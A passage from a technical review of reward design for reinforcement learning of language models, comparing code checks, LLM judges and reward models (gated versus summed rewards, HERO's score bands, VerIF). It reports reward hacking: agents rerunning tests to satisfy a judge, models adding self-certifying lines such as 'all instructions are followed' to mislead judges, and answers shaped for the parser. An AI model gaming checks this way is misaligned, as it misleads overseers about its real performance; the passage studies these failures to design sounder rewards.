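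The naming rule was already in code when the model began to break it, so *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives a better reason for putting structural rules in code. In that paper, a judge helped decide whether a software agent had repeatedly tried to fix and retest its work, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The remedy was a set of programs that detect such repetition and give a score of −1 or 0, so the agent cannot earn points from them.

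### Sum against gate

Suppose a model can write a polished tool that never runs, with $V = 0$ and $J = 0.9$. Or it can make a real attempt, which passes 20% of the time and gets $J = 0.5$ either way. Under the sum $V + \lambda J$ with $\lambda = 1$, the polished failure earns 0.9 and the real attempt earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average. The attempt earns more only if

$$0.2 + 0.5\lambda > 0.9\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda < 0.5$$

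Under the gate $V(1 + \lambda J)$, the attempt earns 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and the polished failure earns nothing.

When the check and judge scores are added, the safe judge weight $\lambda$ depends on how often real attempts pass the check. If they pass only 5% of the time, $\lambda$ must be below 0.125. A weight that is harmless on easy prompts can therefore favour polished failures on hard ones. In Tam and colleagues' run, passing the check was worth about 1.7 points and the judge's weight was 0.5. With the same gap in judge scores, polished failures would have been favoured only if real attempts passed less than about 12% of the time, and the pass rate never fell below 65%.

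To see the effect on GRPO's advantages, take eight rollouts at $\lambda = 1$, with five real attempts, one of which passes, and three polished failures:

| Rollout | Reward, sum | Advantage, sum | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real attempt that passes (1) | 1.5 | 2.19 | 1.5 | 2.65 |
| real attempt that fails (4) | 0.5 | −0.83 | 0 | −0.38 |
| polished failure (3) | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |

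With the sum, training reinforces the polished failures, and the five real attempts have an average advantage of −0.23, compared with +0.23 under the gate.

### Experiments with gates

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, observed this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web. A language model, rather than a code check, judged whether each answer was correct, and it also scored how much of the supporting evidence the response had found and cited. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, the model scored 17.5% when only correct answers could earn evidence points and 14.7% with no evidence points at all. When every rollout could earn them, it scored 13.3%, and this version also did worst on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues explain that overlong rollouts, which score zero, pull down the group average,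 so wrong answers with some evidence points end up above it.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, combined unit tests and a format rule with a trained model that scored the reasoning. When they simply added the scores, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on programming problems stagnated. A soft gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than the sum but worse than a gate that required every test to pass. *What Broke & Why* nevertheless recommends a soft gate for a search agent, where the bonus grows with the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference.

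In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the model had to write a test that exposes a bug and predict the correct output. It did both 27.7% of the time when a learned score for its reasoning counted only after full success, and 23.3% of the time when that score always counted.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found no gain from a gated reward over plain GRPO. But training used only two rollouts per prompt, so the size of the judge's bonus could have little effect after normalisation.

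Developers can also phase the judge out. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge scored the individual steps of a video-editing agent. When the judge's weight in the reward stayed fixed, its scores kept rising after update 30 while the results got worse. Reducing the weight to zero over updates 20 to 30 brought the average result on three kinds of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 without the judge.

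### When every attempt fails

Under a gate, as with a code-only reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. In groups of eight, this happens 17% of the time at a 20% pass rate, 66% at a 5% pass rate, and 92% at a 1% pass rate. *DRIFT* (2026) accordingly treats pass rates from 20% to 80% as the range in which GRPO reliably gets a signal. A gate also withholds the judge's points from correct answers that the check wrongly rejects.

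Such groups are common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on any attempt for 41.7% of problems in a standard set of competition mathematics and 79.2% in a harder set. One pass of training lowered these figures only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

Their remedy works in the opposite way to a gate. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer checker alone determines the update. A trained model that scores each reasoning step is used only when every answer is wrong. They report average accuracy gains of about 12% for this model and 20% for a smaller one. The method depends on the scorer ranking failures sensibly, but their own plots show that its scores track correctness less well on harder problems, where it would be used most. In the tool example, a judge that prefers polished failures to real attempts would do harm in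 groups where every tool fails the code check.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) uses a narrower gate to train teaching agents that edit files and learner records. If the agent damages protected data, a program sets the reward to zero and the judge never runs. Otherwise, graded code checks make up 70% of the reward and the judge's score makes up 30%, so partly successful attempts can still receive different rewards. However, an agent that makes no correct changes can still earn up to 0.30 for good teaching prose.

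More detailed rewards may not help if the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several such methods on a graph-search task that their model never solved at the start. None of the methods got the model to start learning, but adding easier examples to the training data did, with no change to the algorithm.

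## Mathematics answers scored by an answer checker and a reward model

A gate leaves the model with nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, and it withholds points from correct answers that the code check wrongly rejects. Tao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) for mathematics to address both problems. Its reward model ranks the failed answers as well as the passing ones, but only within a narrow range of rewards.

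The second scorer is a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, rather than a prompted judge. It reads a problem and a response and outputs one number, without a rubric or grading instructions. The arithmetic of combining the scores also applies to a judge, because it only requires one pass/fail score and one graded score, but the error rates do not. A judge that scores in coarse steps, like the 0, 0.5 and 1 that Tan and colleagues used, would also leave many ties that a reward model breaks.

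### Missed answers and false alarms

Tao and colleagues first compared several scorers on 750 answers, which three models gave to 250 problems with hard-to-check answers:

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| strict checker (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| newer checker (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
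| reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Judging by the reported accuracies, about 52% of the answers were correct. The newer checker therefore missed about 120 correct answers, while the reward model at its loosest threshold accepted about 170 wrong ones. At a stricter threshold of 7, the reward model accepted fewer correct answers than the checker and still accepted almost a fifth of the wrong ones.

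*Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends measuring a scorer by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. The newer checker gets 0.68 on this measure and the reward model at most 0.51. The paper also finds that accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones, even when the measure is equal. So the reward model would be a poor replacement for the checker, and HERO uses it only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the checker.

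The checker's 32% miss rate is not typical, since half of the problems were either prone to such misses or chosen for their complicated answer formats. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The reward model's errors also vary with the data. On a set with artificially corrupted wrong answers, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

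### Two score bands

The model writes eight rollouts per problem, and the checker splits them into passes and failures. Within each set, HERO stretches the reward model's scores $s$ so that the lowest lands at the bottom of a fixed band and the highest at the top:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if } V = 0 \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if } V = 1 \end{cases}$$

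With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, failures receive between −0.1 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.1. The best failure can reach $\alpha$ and the worst pass $1 - \beta$, so the bands stay apart if $\alpha < 1 - \beta$, or

$$\alpha + \beta < 1$$

The paper allows both parameters to be as high as 1, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee this, but the values in the experiments, 0.05 to 0.2, easily satisfy it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents, refining rewards only among attempts with the same test result.

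As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives four rollouts scores of 2, 6, 8 and 3. The table compares a group in which the first two pass with one in which all four fail:

| Reward-model score | Reward, first two pass | Advantage | Reward, all fail | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.10 | −1.15 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.10 | −0.78 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
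| 3 | −0.10 | −1.18 | −0.07 | −0.73 |

In the mixed group, the third rollout has the highest reward-model score but still ranks below both rollouts that passed. A plain sum of these scores would have put it first.

The bands preserve the order of passes and failures, but not always the sign of the advantage. Suppose one of eight rollouts passes and gets 0.9, one failure gets 0.1 and the other six get about −0.1. The group average is about 0.05, so the failure that scored 0.1 gets a small positive advantage. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ this cannot happen in a group of eight.

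### Results

Tao and colleagues first gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised training on its own correct solutions, then trained it on three sets of 2,000 problems. The easy-to-check set contained problems whose generated solution passed the checker, and the hard-to-check set contained those whose solution failed. A solution can also fail because it is wrong, so the hard-to-check set probably includes many problems that are hard to solve.

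| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| easy to check | reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| hard to check | reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| half of each | reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
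| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

On the hard-to-check tests, GPT-4o served as the reference judge and compared each answer with a reference answer. HERO's best result there, 66.3, came from training on easy-to-check problems. When the training problems were hard to check, which is the situation that motivated the method, its lead over the checker shrank to 2.3 points. Tao and colleagues explain that the checker then rejects nearly everything on many prompts, which weakens the signal. (Their text also gives 47.4 as the checker's score on hard-to-check tests after this training, but in their table that figure belongs to the easy tests.)

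The pattern was different for a second model, OctoThinker-8B. HERO's lead on hard-to-check tests was largest after training on hard-to-check problems, when it scored 34.6, compared with 30.9 for the reward model and 27.8 for the checker. After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO had the highest average on the two hard-to-check tests but scored lower than the checker on one of them (28.4 against 31.6).

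Part of the improvement over the checker may come from recognising more correct answers. Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base using only a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide whether each answer was correct. The trained model scored 62.5 on the hard-to-check tests after easy training and 63.3 after mixed training, where HERO scored 64.1. No run combined this judge with the checker, so the experiments don't show how well the bands would work with a judge.

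The ablations used the easy training set, and their only test on hard-to-check problems was the 250-problem test from the scorer comparison. Accuracy was 62.2% without graded scores, 65.2% with grading among passes only, 68.4% with grading among failures only and 73.2% with both. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger gave 71.4%. Each model answered every problem once, so four points is about ten answers, and each result seems to come from a single training run. The gain from 62.2% to 73.2% is probably real, but the smaller steps are less certain.

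Grading answers that fail the checker could help for two reasons. The reward model may recognise correct answers that the checker rejected, or it may prefer wrong answers with better reasoning. A manual count of the correct answers among the top-ranked failures would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

### When every answer fails

Tao and colleagues say that the bands preserve correctness. This holds for groups with both passes and failures, as long as the checker is right. When every answer in a group fails, the reward model alone determines the ranking.

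The bands were also meant to keep the reward model's influence small, but they don't do so in a unanimous group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the width of the band, so HERO's advantages are the same as training on the reward model alone would give, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the example above, the all-fail rewards span only 0.2, but their advantages run from −1.15 to 1.36, a wider range than in the mixed group. The same amplification made a judge's small gap count 36 times as much in an earlier example.

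The paper does not specify the setting that determines whether this happened in the actual runs. Tao and colleagues trained with the software library verl, where the division stays on unless the user switches it off, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* documentation. Their lists of settings mention no such change, so the division was probably on. Switching it off can help when a language model gives graded scores. In a diagnostic run in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), doing so led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

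Training on the reward model alone shows what can go wrong in all-fail groups. When the training problems were hard to check, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then to almost zero. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy stayed near 80%. HERO's reported scores after training on hard-to-check problems show no collapse, but the paper's training curves for HERO cover only easy-to-check problems, where all-fail groups should be less common.

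The paper's evidence that the reward model is reliable does not cover this use either. In one batch of rollouts from easy training, Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored a passing answer above a failing one from the same group. The median was 92%, though in 13.7% of groups it did little better than chance. This measure requires both passes and failures, so it tests the comparison that the bands already determine, not how well the reward model ranks several failures against each other.

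### Extra weight for widely spread scores

HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary. If $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\bar\sigma$ its running average over prompts, the weight in the reported runs was

$$w = 0.4 + \frac{2.6}{1 + e^{-6(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

The idea is that a wide spread marks a difficult prompt from which the model can learn more. The weight rises steeply with $\sigma$. It is 2.88 when $\sigma$ is half a point above average and 0.52, less than a fifth as much, when $\sigma$ is half a point below. Half a point is small for a reward model whose plausible thresholds range from 1 to 7.

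A wide spread in scores may also reflect differences in length or wording. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained against a scorer of reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain once its responses were rephrased. If such differences also affect AceMath-7B-RM's scores, HERO would give the most weight to the prompts where they affect the scores most. When the checker fails every response in a group, its verdicts would not counteract this.

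However, the weight is the same for every rollout in a group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it as well. The ablation still found 73.2% with the weight and 69.4% without it. If the division was on and the weight multiplied the rewards, as in the formula, that difference must be due to chance. But the software may have applied the weight after normalisation, since the paper's heading for this step mentions "advantage reweighting". Normalisation would then remove the bands' limit on size but not the weight, which is the worst combination for an all-fail group with spurious differences.

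If the division was off, the bands limit the reward model's influence, but the weight loosens that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the maximum weight of 3, rewards in a group where every answer fails can span 0.6. On a prompt with the minimum weight, passes and failures differ by only about 0.4. The reward model's ranking of failures on one prompt could therefore produce a larger update than the checker's pass/fail result on another.

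### Why simple blending did worse

In Appendix A.3, Tao and colleagues replaced the bands with a weighted average of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score, again training on easy problems:

| Weight on the checker | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best blend did about as well as the checker alone, which scored 58.3 and 61.0. The paper describes this kind of blending as destabilising, but the final scores look more like a failure to improve.

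If all these runs used GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a blend and HERO give the same advantages in every unanimous group, before any later weighting. HERO without its prompt weight still scored 69.4 on the hard-to-check problems, eight points above the best blend. Under that condition, most of this lead would have to come from mixed groups, where HERO's bands prevent a high reward-model score from lifting a failure above a pass.

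The comparison may also be unfair to blending, because the paper doesn't say whether it rescaled the reward model's scores first. If it used raw scores, an answer that failed the check could outscore one that passed if the reward model rated it just over one point higher at equal weights, or just over nine points higher when the checker's weight was 0.9. A blend with properly scaled scores might have come closer to HERO.

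### Writing for the parser

HERO relies on the checker's verdict to assign the bands, so it also inherits the checker's false negatives, which are correct answers that the checker rejects. The reasons are often trivial. The strictest checker that Tao and colleagues tested rejected the correct answer $f(x) = 2x$ because the model had put it in an answer box. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" being rejected when the reference answer is "180 minutes".

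In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often checkers reject correct answers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of Math-Verify, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one. The rewrites are artificial, so the rates for real model outputs will differ.

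In a group with one correct answer in an accepted form, one correct answer in a rejected form and two wrong answers, the checker alone gives the accepted answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training thus discourages the rejected correct answer as strongly as the wrong ones. A gate gives the same advantages, even if the judge accepts the correct answer that the checker rejected.

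HERO softens the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rejected correct answer gets at most 0.1, and if the wrong answers get 0 and −0.1, the correct answer's advantage is −0.32. Its advantage is clearly positive only in groups where nearly every answer fails, and only if the reward model ranks it highly.

Over many updates, this teaches the model to fit its answers to the parser, the part of the checker that extracts and reads them. If a model solves 60% of problems but writes only half of its correct answers in an accepted form, its average reward is 0.30. The model could double this to 0.60 by always using an accepted form, without solving any more problems, whereas solving every problem with its current mix of forms would raise the reward only to 0.50. A gate can increase the incentive further because an accepted answer also earns the judge's points. GRPO's division cancels much of that increase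 if the judge gives the accepted answers similar scores.

Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English, and others that added an answer box to pass Math-Verify. Adding a box is harmless in itself, but it can make a model look better than it is. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward came from an answer checker without a judge. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, scores rose by an average of 22.5 points when common answer-extraction programs were used, but by only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that also read answers stated in ordinary text.

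Lyu therefore estimates that 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format, and an independent reading of the responses by language models gave 77%. The share of readable answers that came with a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3%. In a 32-billion-parameter model from a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, partly because its starting model already used the box when asked.

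A more direct fix is to correct the checker's verdict before computing the reward. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that reviews answers the checker has rejected. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the review improves results by 2.6 to 2.8 points. With this review, a correct answer in an unusual form can get full credit, while HERO would leave it in the lower band. But any wrong answer that the reviewer accepts also gets full credit, and Gupta and Joshi note that the reviewer's rate of such errors is unreported.

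Even with a low error rate, the reviewer might not be safe to train against. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that overall error rates do not predict whether systematic checking errors will merely slow training or ruin it. A reviewer that accepts one easily repeated kind of wrong answer could do more harm than a checker that rejects many correct ones.

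## Instruction following with code for countable constraints and a judge for the rest

In HERO, the answer checker and the reward model both score the same mathematics answer. A user's instruction, by contrast, often contains several separate demands, such as a word limit, a required keyword and a friendly tone. Developers can check the first two with code and leave the tone to a judge. The code and the judge then mostly score different things, but they can still overlap, and the developer has to combine many verdicts into one reward.

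### VerIF's division of labour

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, call a constraint hard if a simple program can check it and soft if checking it requires understanding the text. In their method, VerIF, code checks length, format and keywords, and a judge checks style and content. The code score $V$ is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model called QwQ, reads all the soft constraints at once and gives $J = 1$ only if the response meets all of them. The reward is the average:

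$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}J$$

This is the plain sum with $\lambda = 1$, up to a factor of two. A response that breaks every countable rule can still get half the maximum reward.

The training set contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Peng and colleagues count format constraints as soft in their appendix, because code cannot easily check some of them, such as a required hierarchy of sections. By that definition, 77.7% of the constraints are soft, so an average instruction has one or two hard constraints and about five soft ones. A single word limit can therefore carry as much weight as five constraints scored by the judge combined.

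Before training, they tested how often each method picks the better of two responses, where the worse one breaks only hard or only soft constraints:

| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| judge only (QwQ) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| code and judge | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the low scores presumably mean that ties count as errors. The judge did especially badly on length and keyword constraints, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models being bad at counting.

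### What each component added in training

Training with VerIF raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. Peng and colleagues also trained the Tülu model with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
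| none (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| judge only, soft constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| judge only, all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers many kinds of constraint, including soft ones.

These runs include the four conditions needed to estimate an interaction, though the outcome is a benchmark score rather than the frequency of a habit. If the judge-only run is the one with soft constraints, $I$ is 2.0 points on IFEval, −3.7 on Multi-IF and 3.0 on CFBench. These values are small and differ in sign, and each condition seems to be a single run, so the gains from code and judge are roughly additive. Code alone lowered the CFBench score by four points, and adding the judge raised it by more than that.

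The judge was also more useful for countable rules than the first test suggested. A model trained with the judge scoring all the constraints came within three points of the full method on IFEval. However, Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint, usually within the first 200 steps. This inflates the IFEval scores and may have ended the runs before the model learned to exploit either the code checks or the judge.

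The choice of judge mattered more than the judges' accuracy on pairs would suggest. Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason at length before answering, was only about three points behind QwQ on soft constraints (45.3% against 48.1%), but using it in training lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.9%. Judges tend to make more errors on compound criteria, and Peng and colleagues suspect that a single verdict on all the soft constraints is too hard without step-by-step reasoning. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another combination of scripts and a judge, where replacing the judge's checklist with one question lowered the IFEval score by 4.25 points.

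### Responses that certify themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a judge to score every criterion in the rubric, including word counts, with no code checks. A response received a reward of 1 only if it met every criterion. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick this way, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference judge, and the share of responses that met every criterion on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

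In early runs, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving unearned rewards. Nobody had planted this bias in the judge. The reward had no code component, so the habit cannot have come from an interaction between code checks and the judge.

He et al. made two fixes. First, they fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts. Its agreement with people, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised training and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

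They write that the added criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments". The published evidence is a general description and one example for each repair, with no count of self-certifying responses. In the example for the criteria, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers. The model trained without the criteria follows most jokes with a note on how it meets the requirements, then repeats the whole set, while the model trained with the criteria tells only the five jokes. If both runs used the fine-tuned judge, as the standard set-up did, fine-tuning the judge was not enough on its own to prevent self-certifying responses.

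The example for the fine-tuned judge is less reassuring. The prompt asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. With the original judge, the model learned to tally its exclamation marks in the response and rewrite the invitation several times. With the fine-tuned judge, the model wrote a clean invitation but used ten exclamation marks. A one-line program would have caught the error. Code could also enforce part of the completeness criterion by checking whether the response hit the length limit.

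The added criteria probably worked as well as they did because the reward was all-or-nothing. A response that contains a self-evaluation gets no reward, even if it meets every other criterion. If the reward were the average over nine criteria, the self-evaluation would lower it by only a ninth, and might still raise the total if it led the judge to pass the response on two others.

### When the judge scores the code rules again

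VerIF gives the judge only the soft constraints. Developers who ask a judge about overall quality instead may find that it scores length or format a second time. Suppose the reward is $\frac{1}{2}V + \frac{1}{2}J$, where $V$ is a length rule, and the judge's score depends 40% on its own impression of the length, $L$, and 60% on style, $S$. If the judge's impression always matches the code, so that $L = V$, the reward becomes

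$$R = 0.5V + 0.5(0.4V + 0.6S) = 0.7V + 0.3S$$

The developer intended equal weights, but length now counts more than twice as much as style. If the judge gives long responses higher scores and the rule requires short ones, $L$ may be closer to $1 - V$. If $L = 1 - V$, the reward is $0.2 + 0.3V + 0.3S$, so the judge's bias has reduced the rule's weight from 0.5 to 0.3.

A gate removes the double counting, since an accurate judge gives every response that passes the rule the same credit for length. The contradiction remains, because a judge that scores longer responses higher will still push the model towards the word limit.

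In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained with a mixture that has this problem. Code scored the share of constraints that a response met, and a judge could add a bonus of 0.1 if at least one was met. The judge was prompted to rate helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and also how well the response followed the constraints. The paper's reward formula lists the constraints among the judge's inputs, but its appendix describes the judge as rating the response against the request alone. If the judge saw the constraints, the reward counted them twice. If it did not, it may have marked responses down for oddities that the constraints required. No run tested a judge prompt without the constraint criterion, so the size of either effect is unknown.

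*STAIF* (2026) trains on the two kinds of constraint in separate stages, so no combined reward can count a rule twice. The later stage could still undo some of what the model learned in the earlier one.

### Meeting a rule at the reader's expense

A response can also satisfy a code rule in a way that lowers the judge's score. Yoon and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which explained a topic well when given only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but the average quality score from three reference judges fell from 9.33 to 2.00 out of 10.

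Most measurements of this effect come from code-only rewards. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on code checks alone. On average, the share of prompts with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality, as scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Part of that drop could come from obeying awkward rules, but quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the check before training, so it had learned worse ways of meeting rules it could already meet.

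A second scorer helps, at a cost. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the code-only model answered a question about flower prices with a long run of bold keywords. The repair used a trained reward model with score $S$ and a threshold of 7:

$$R = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

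On AlpacaEval 2, which measures general response quality with a judge, the score was 33.5 before training, 21.3 after code-only training and 31.6 with this mixture. On IFBench, a harder set of countable constraints, the scores were 25.5, 44.6 and about 30. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the mixture therefore recovered most of the lost quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. If $V$ is the share of rules met, the formula also oddly gives a poor response a lower reward for meeting a third of them (−0.17) than for meeting none (0).

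Guo and colleagues required a response to pass the scripts, the judged criteria and a separate judge's check that it fulfilled the user's intent. They measured shortcuts with trap prompts that never affected the reward, such as one testing whether the model copies a placeholder instead of writing a title. The shortcut rate reached 65.7% when only scripts set the reward. Adding judged criteria reduced it slightly, and they report that the intent check lowered it from 14.5% to 7.6%. A judge that checks style and coherence may therefore miss an empty response unless it also checks whether the response does the task.

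### Average against all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a garden chair in at most 60 words that uses "oak" twice and sounds friendly. Code checks the length and the keyword, and a judge checks the tone. The table shows the rewards for four invented rollouts under an average over the three criteria, VerIF's average of two components, and all-or-nothing scoring:

| Rollout | Length | Keyword | Tone | Average of criteria | VerIF | All-or-nothing |
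|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good description | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| list of keywords | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| friendly, 63 words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| breaks all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the judge wrongly rejects the tone of the good description, all-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout zero and the model learns nothing. Under either average, the first three rollouts tie with an advantage of 0.58 each and the last gets −1.73. The model still learns to avoid the worst response, but training no longer favors the good description over the keyword list.

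If the judge instead wrongly accepts the keyword list, the list's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.00 under all-or-nothing scoring, and from 0.23 to 0.82 under the average of criteria. The same wrong verdict therefore changes the advantage almost three times as much under all-or-nothing scoring.

A program that always fails has different effects. Suppose a typo makes the keyword check reject every response. All-or-nothing scoring then provides no training signal on this prompt. With the average of criteria, the keyword check adds nothing to any reward, so the other two criteria alone determine the advantages. With VerIF's average, the whole code component is always zero, so the length rule has no effect either.

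All-or-nothing scoring becomes less reliable as rubrics get longer. If a judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion with probability $e$, independently of the others, a response that satisfies all $n$ criteria earns its reward with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e = 5\%$, that probability is about 70% for seven criteria and 60% for ten. The rubrics in He and colleagues' benchmark average between six and ten criteria, depending on the category.

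These consequences follow from the arithmetic, and none of the papers injected faults to measure them. Two papers compared the scoring rules in ordinary training and got opposite results. He and colleagues, using a judge-only reward, reached 58.1% with all-or-nothing scoring and 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. They report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%. Their benchmark also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours all-or-nothing scoring.

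*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules in a reward that combined code checks for hard constraints with a judge for soft ones. Over three models and seven benchmarks, averaging did better in 17 of 21 comparisons, even though the evaluation too counted only responses that met every constraint. The differences were small, at most 2.8 points. A plausible explanation is that these models, which at 3 to 7 billion parameters are far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, rarely met every constraint and needed partial credit to learn at all. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the fraction of criteria met for the same reason, but a judge scores even the countable ones.

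Averaging has the same drawback as any summed reward, because the keyword list and the 63-word description earn the same total. Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the prompt. When a response fails, the method deletes the constraints the response broke from the instruction and trains on the pair as a success. This beat both scoring rules in all 21 comparisons, though it still depends on correct verdicts. If the judge wrongly accepts the tone of the keyword list, the list counts as a full success and no constraint is deleted.

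## How seeing the reasoning changes a judge's verdict

When a response certifies itself, the misleading text is in the output, where any judge will read it. Such text can also appear in the reasoning trace, but there it affects the reward only if the judge sees the trace. Some developers deliberately show the trace to the judge. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) adds a judge's score for the trace's coherence to the usual format and answer rewards, and *AutoRubric* (2025) combines answer correctness with the share of reasoning checkpoints that a judge finds in the trace. Others, like the developers of Qwen-AgentWorld, remove the trace before judging.

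*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how much seeing the reasoning changes a judge's verdict. The study did not train a model or compute a reward, so its results show how judges behave but not what a model would learn from their verdicts.

### The same answers with and without the trace

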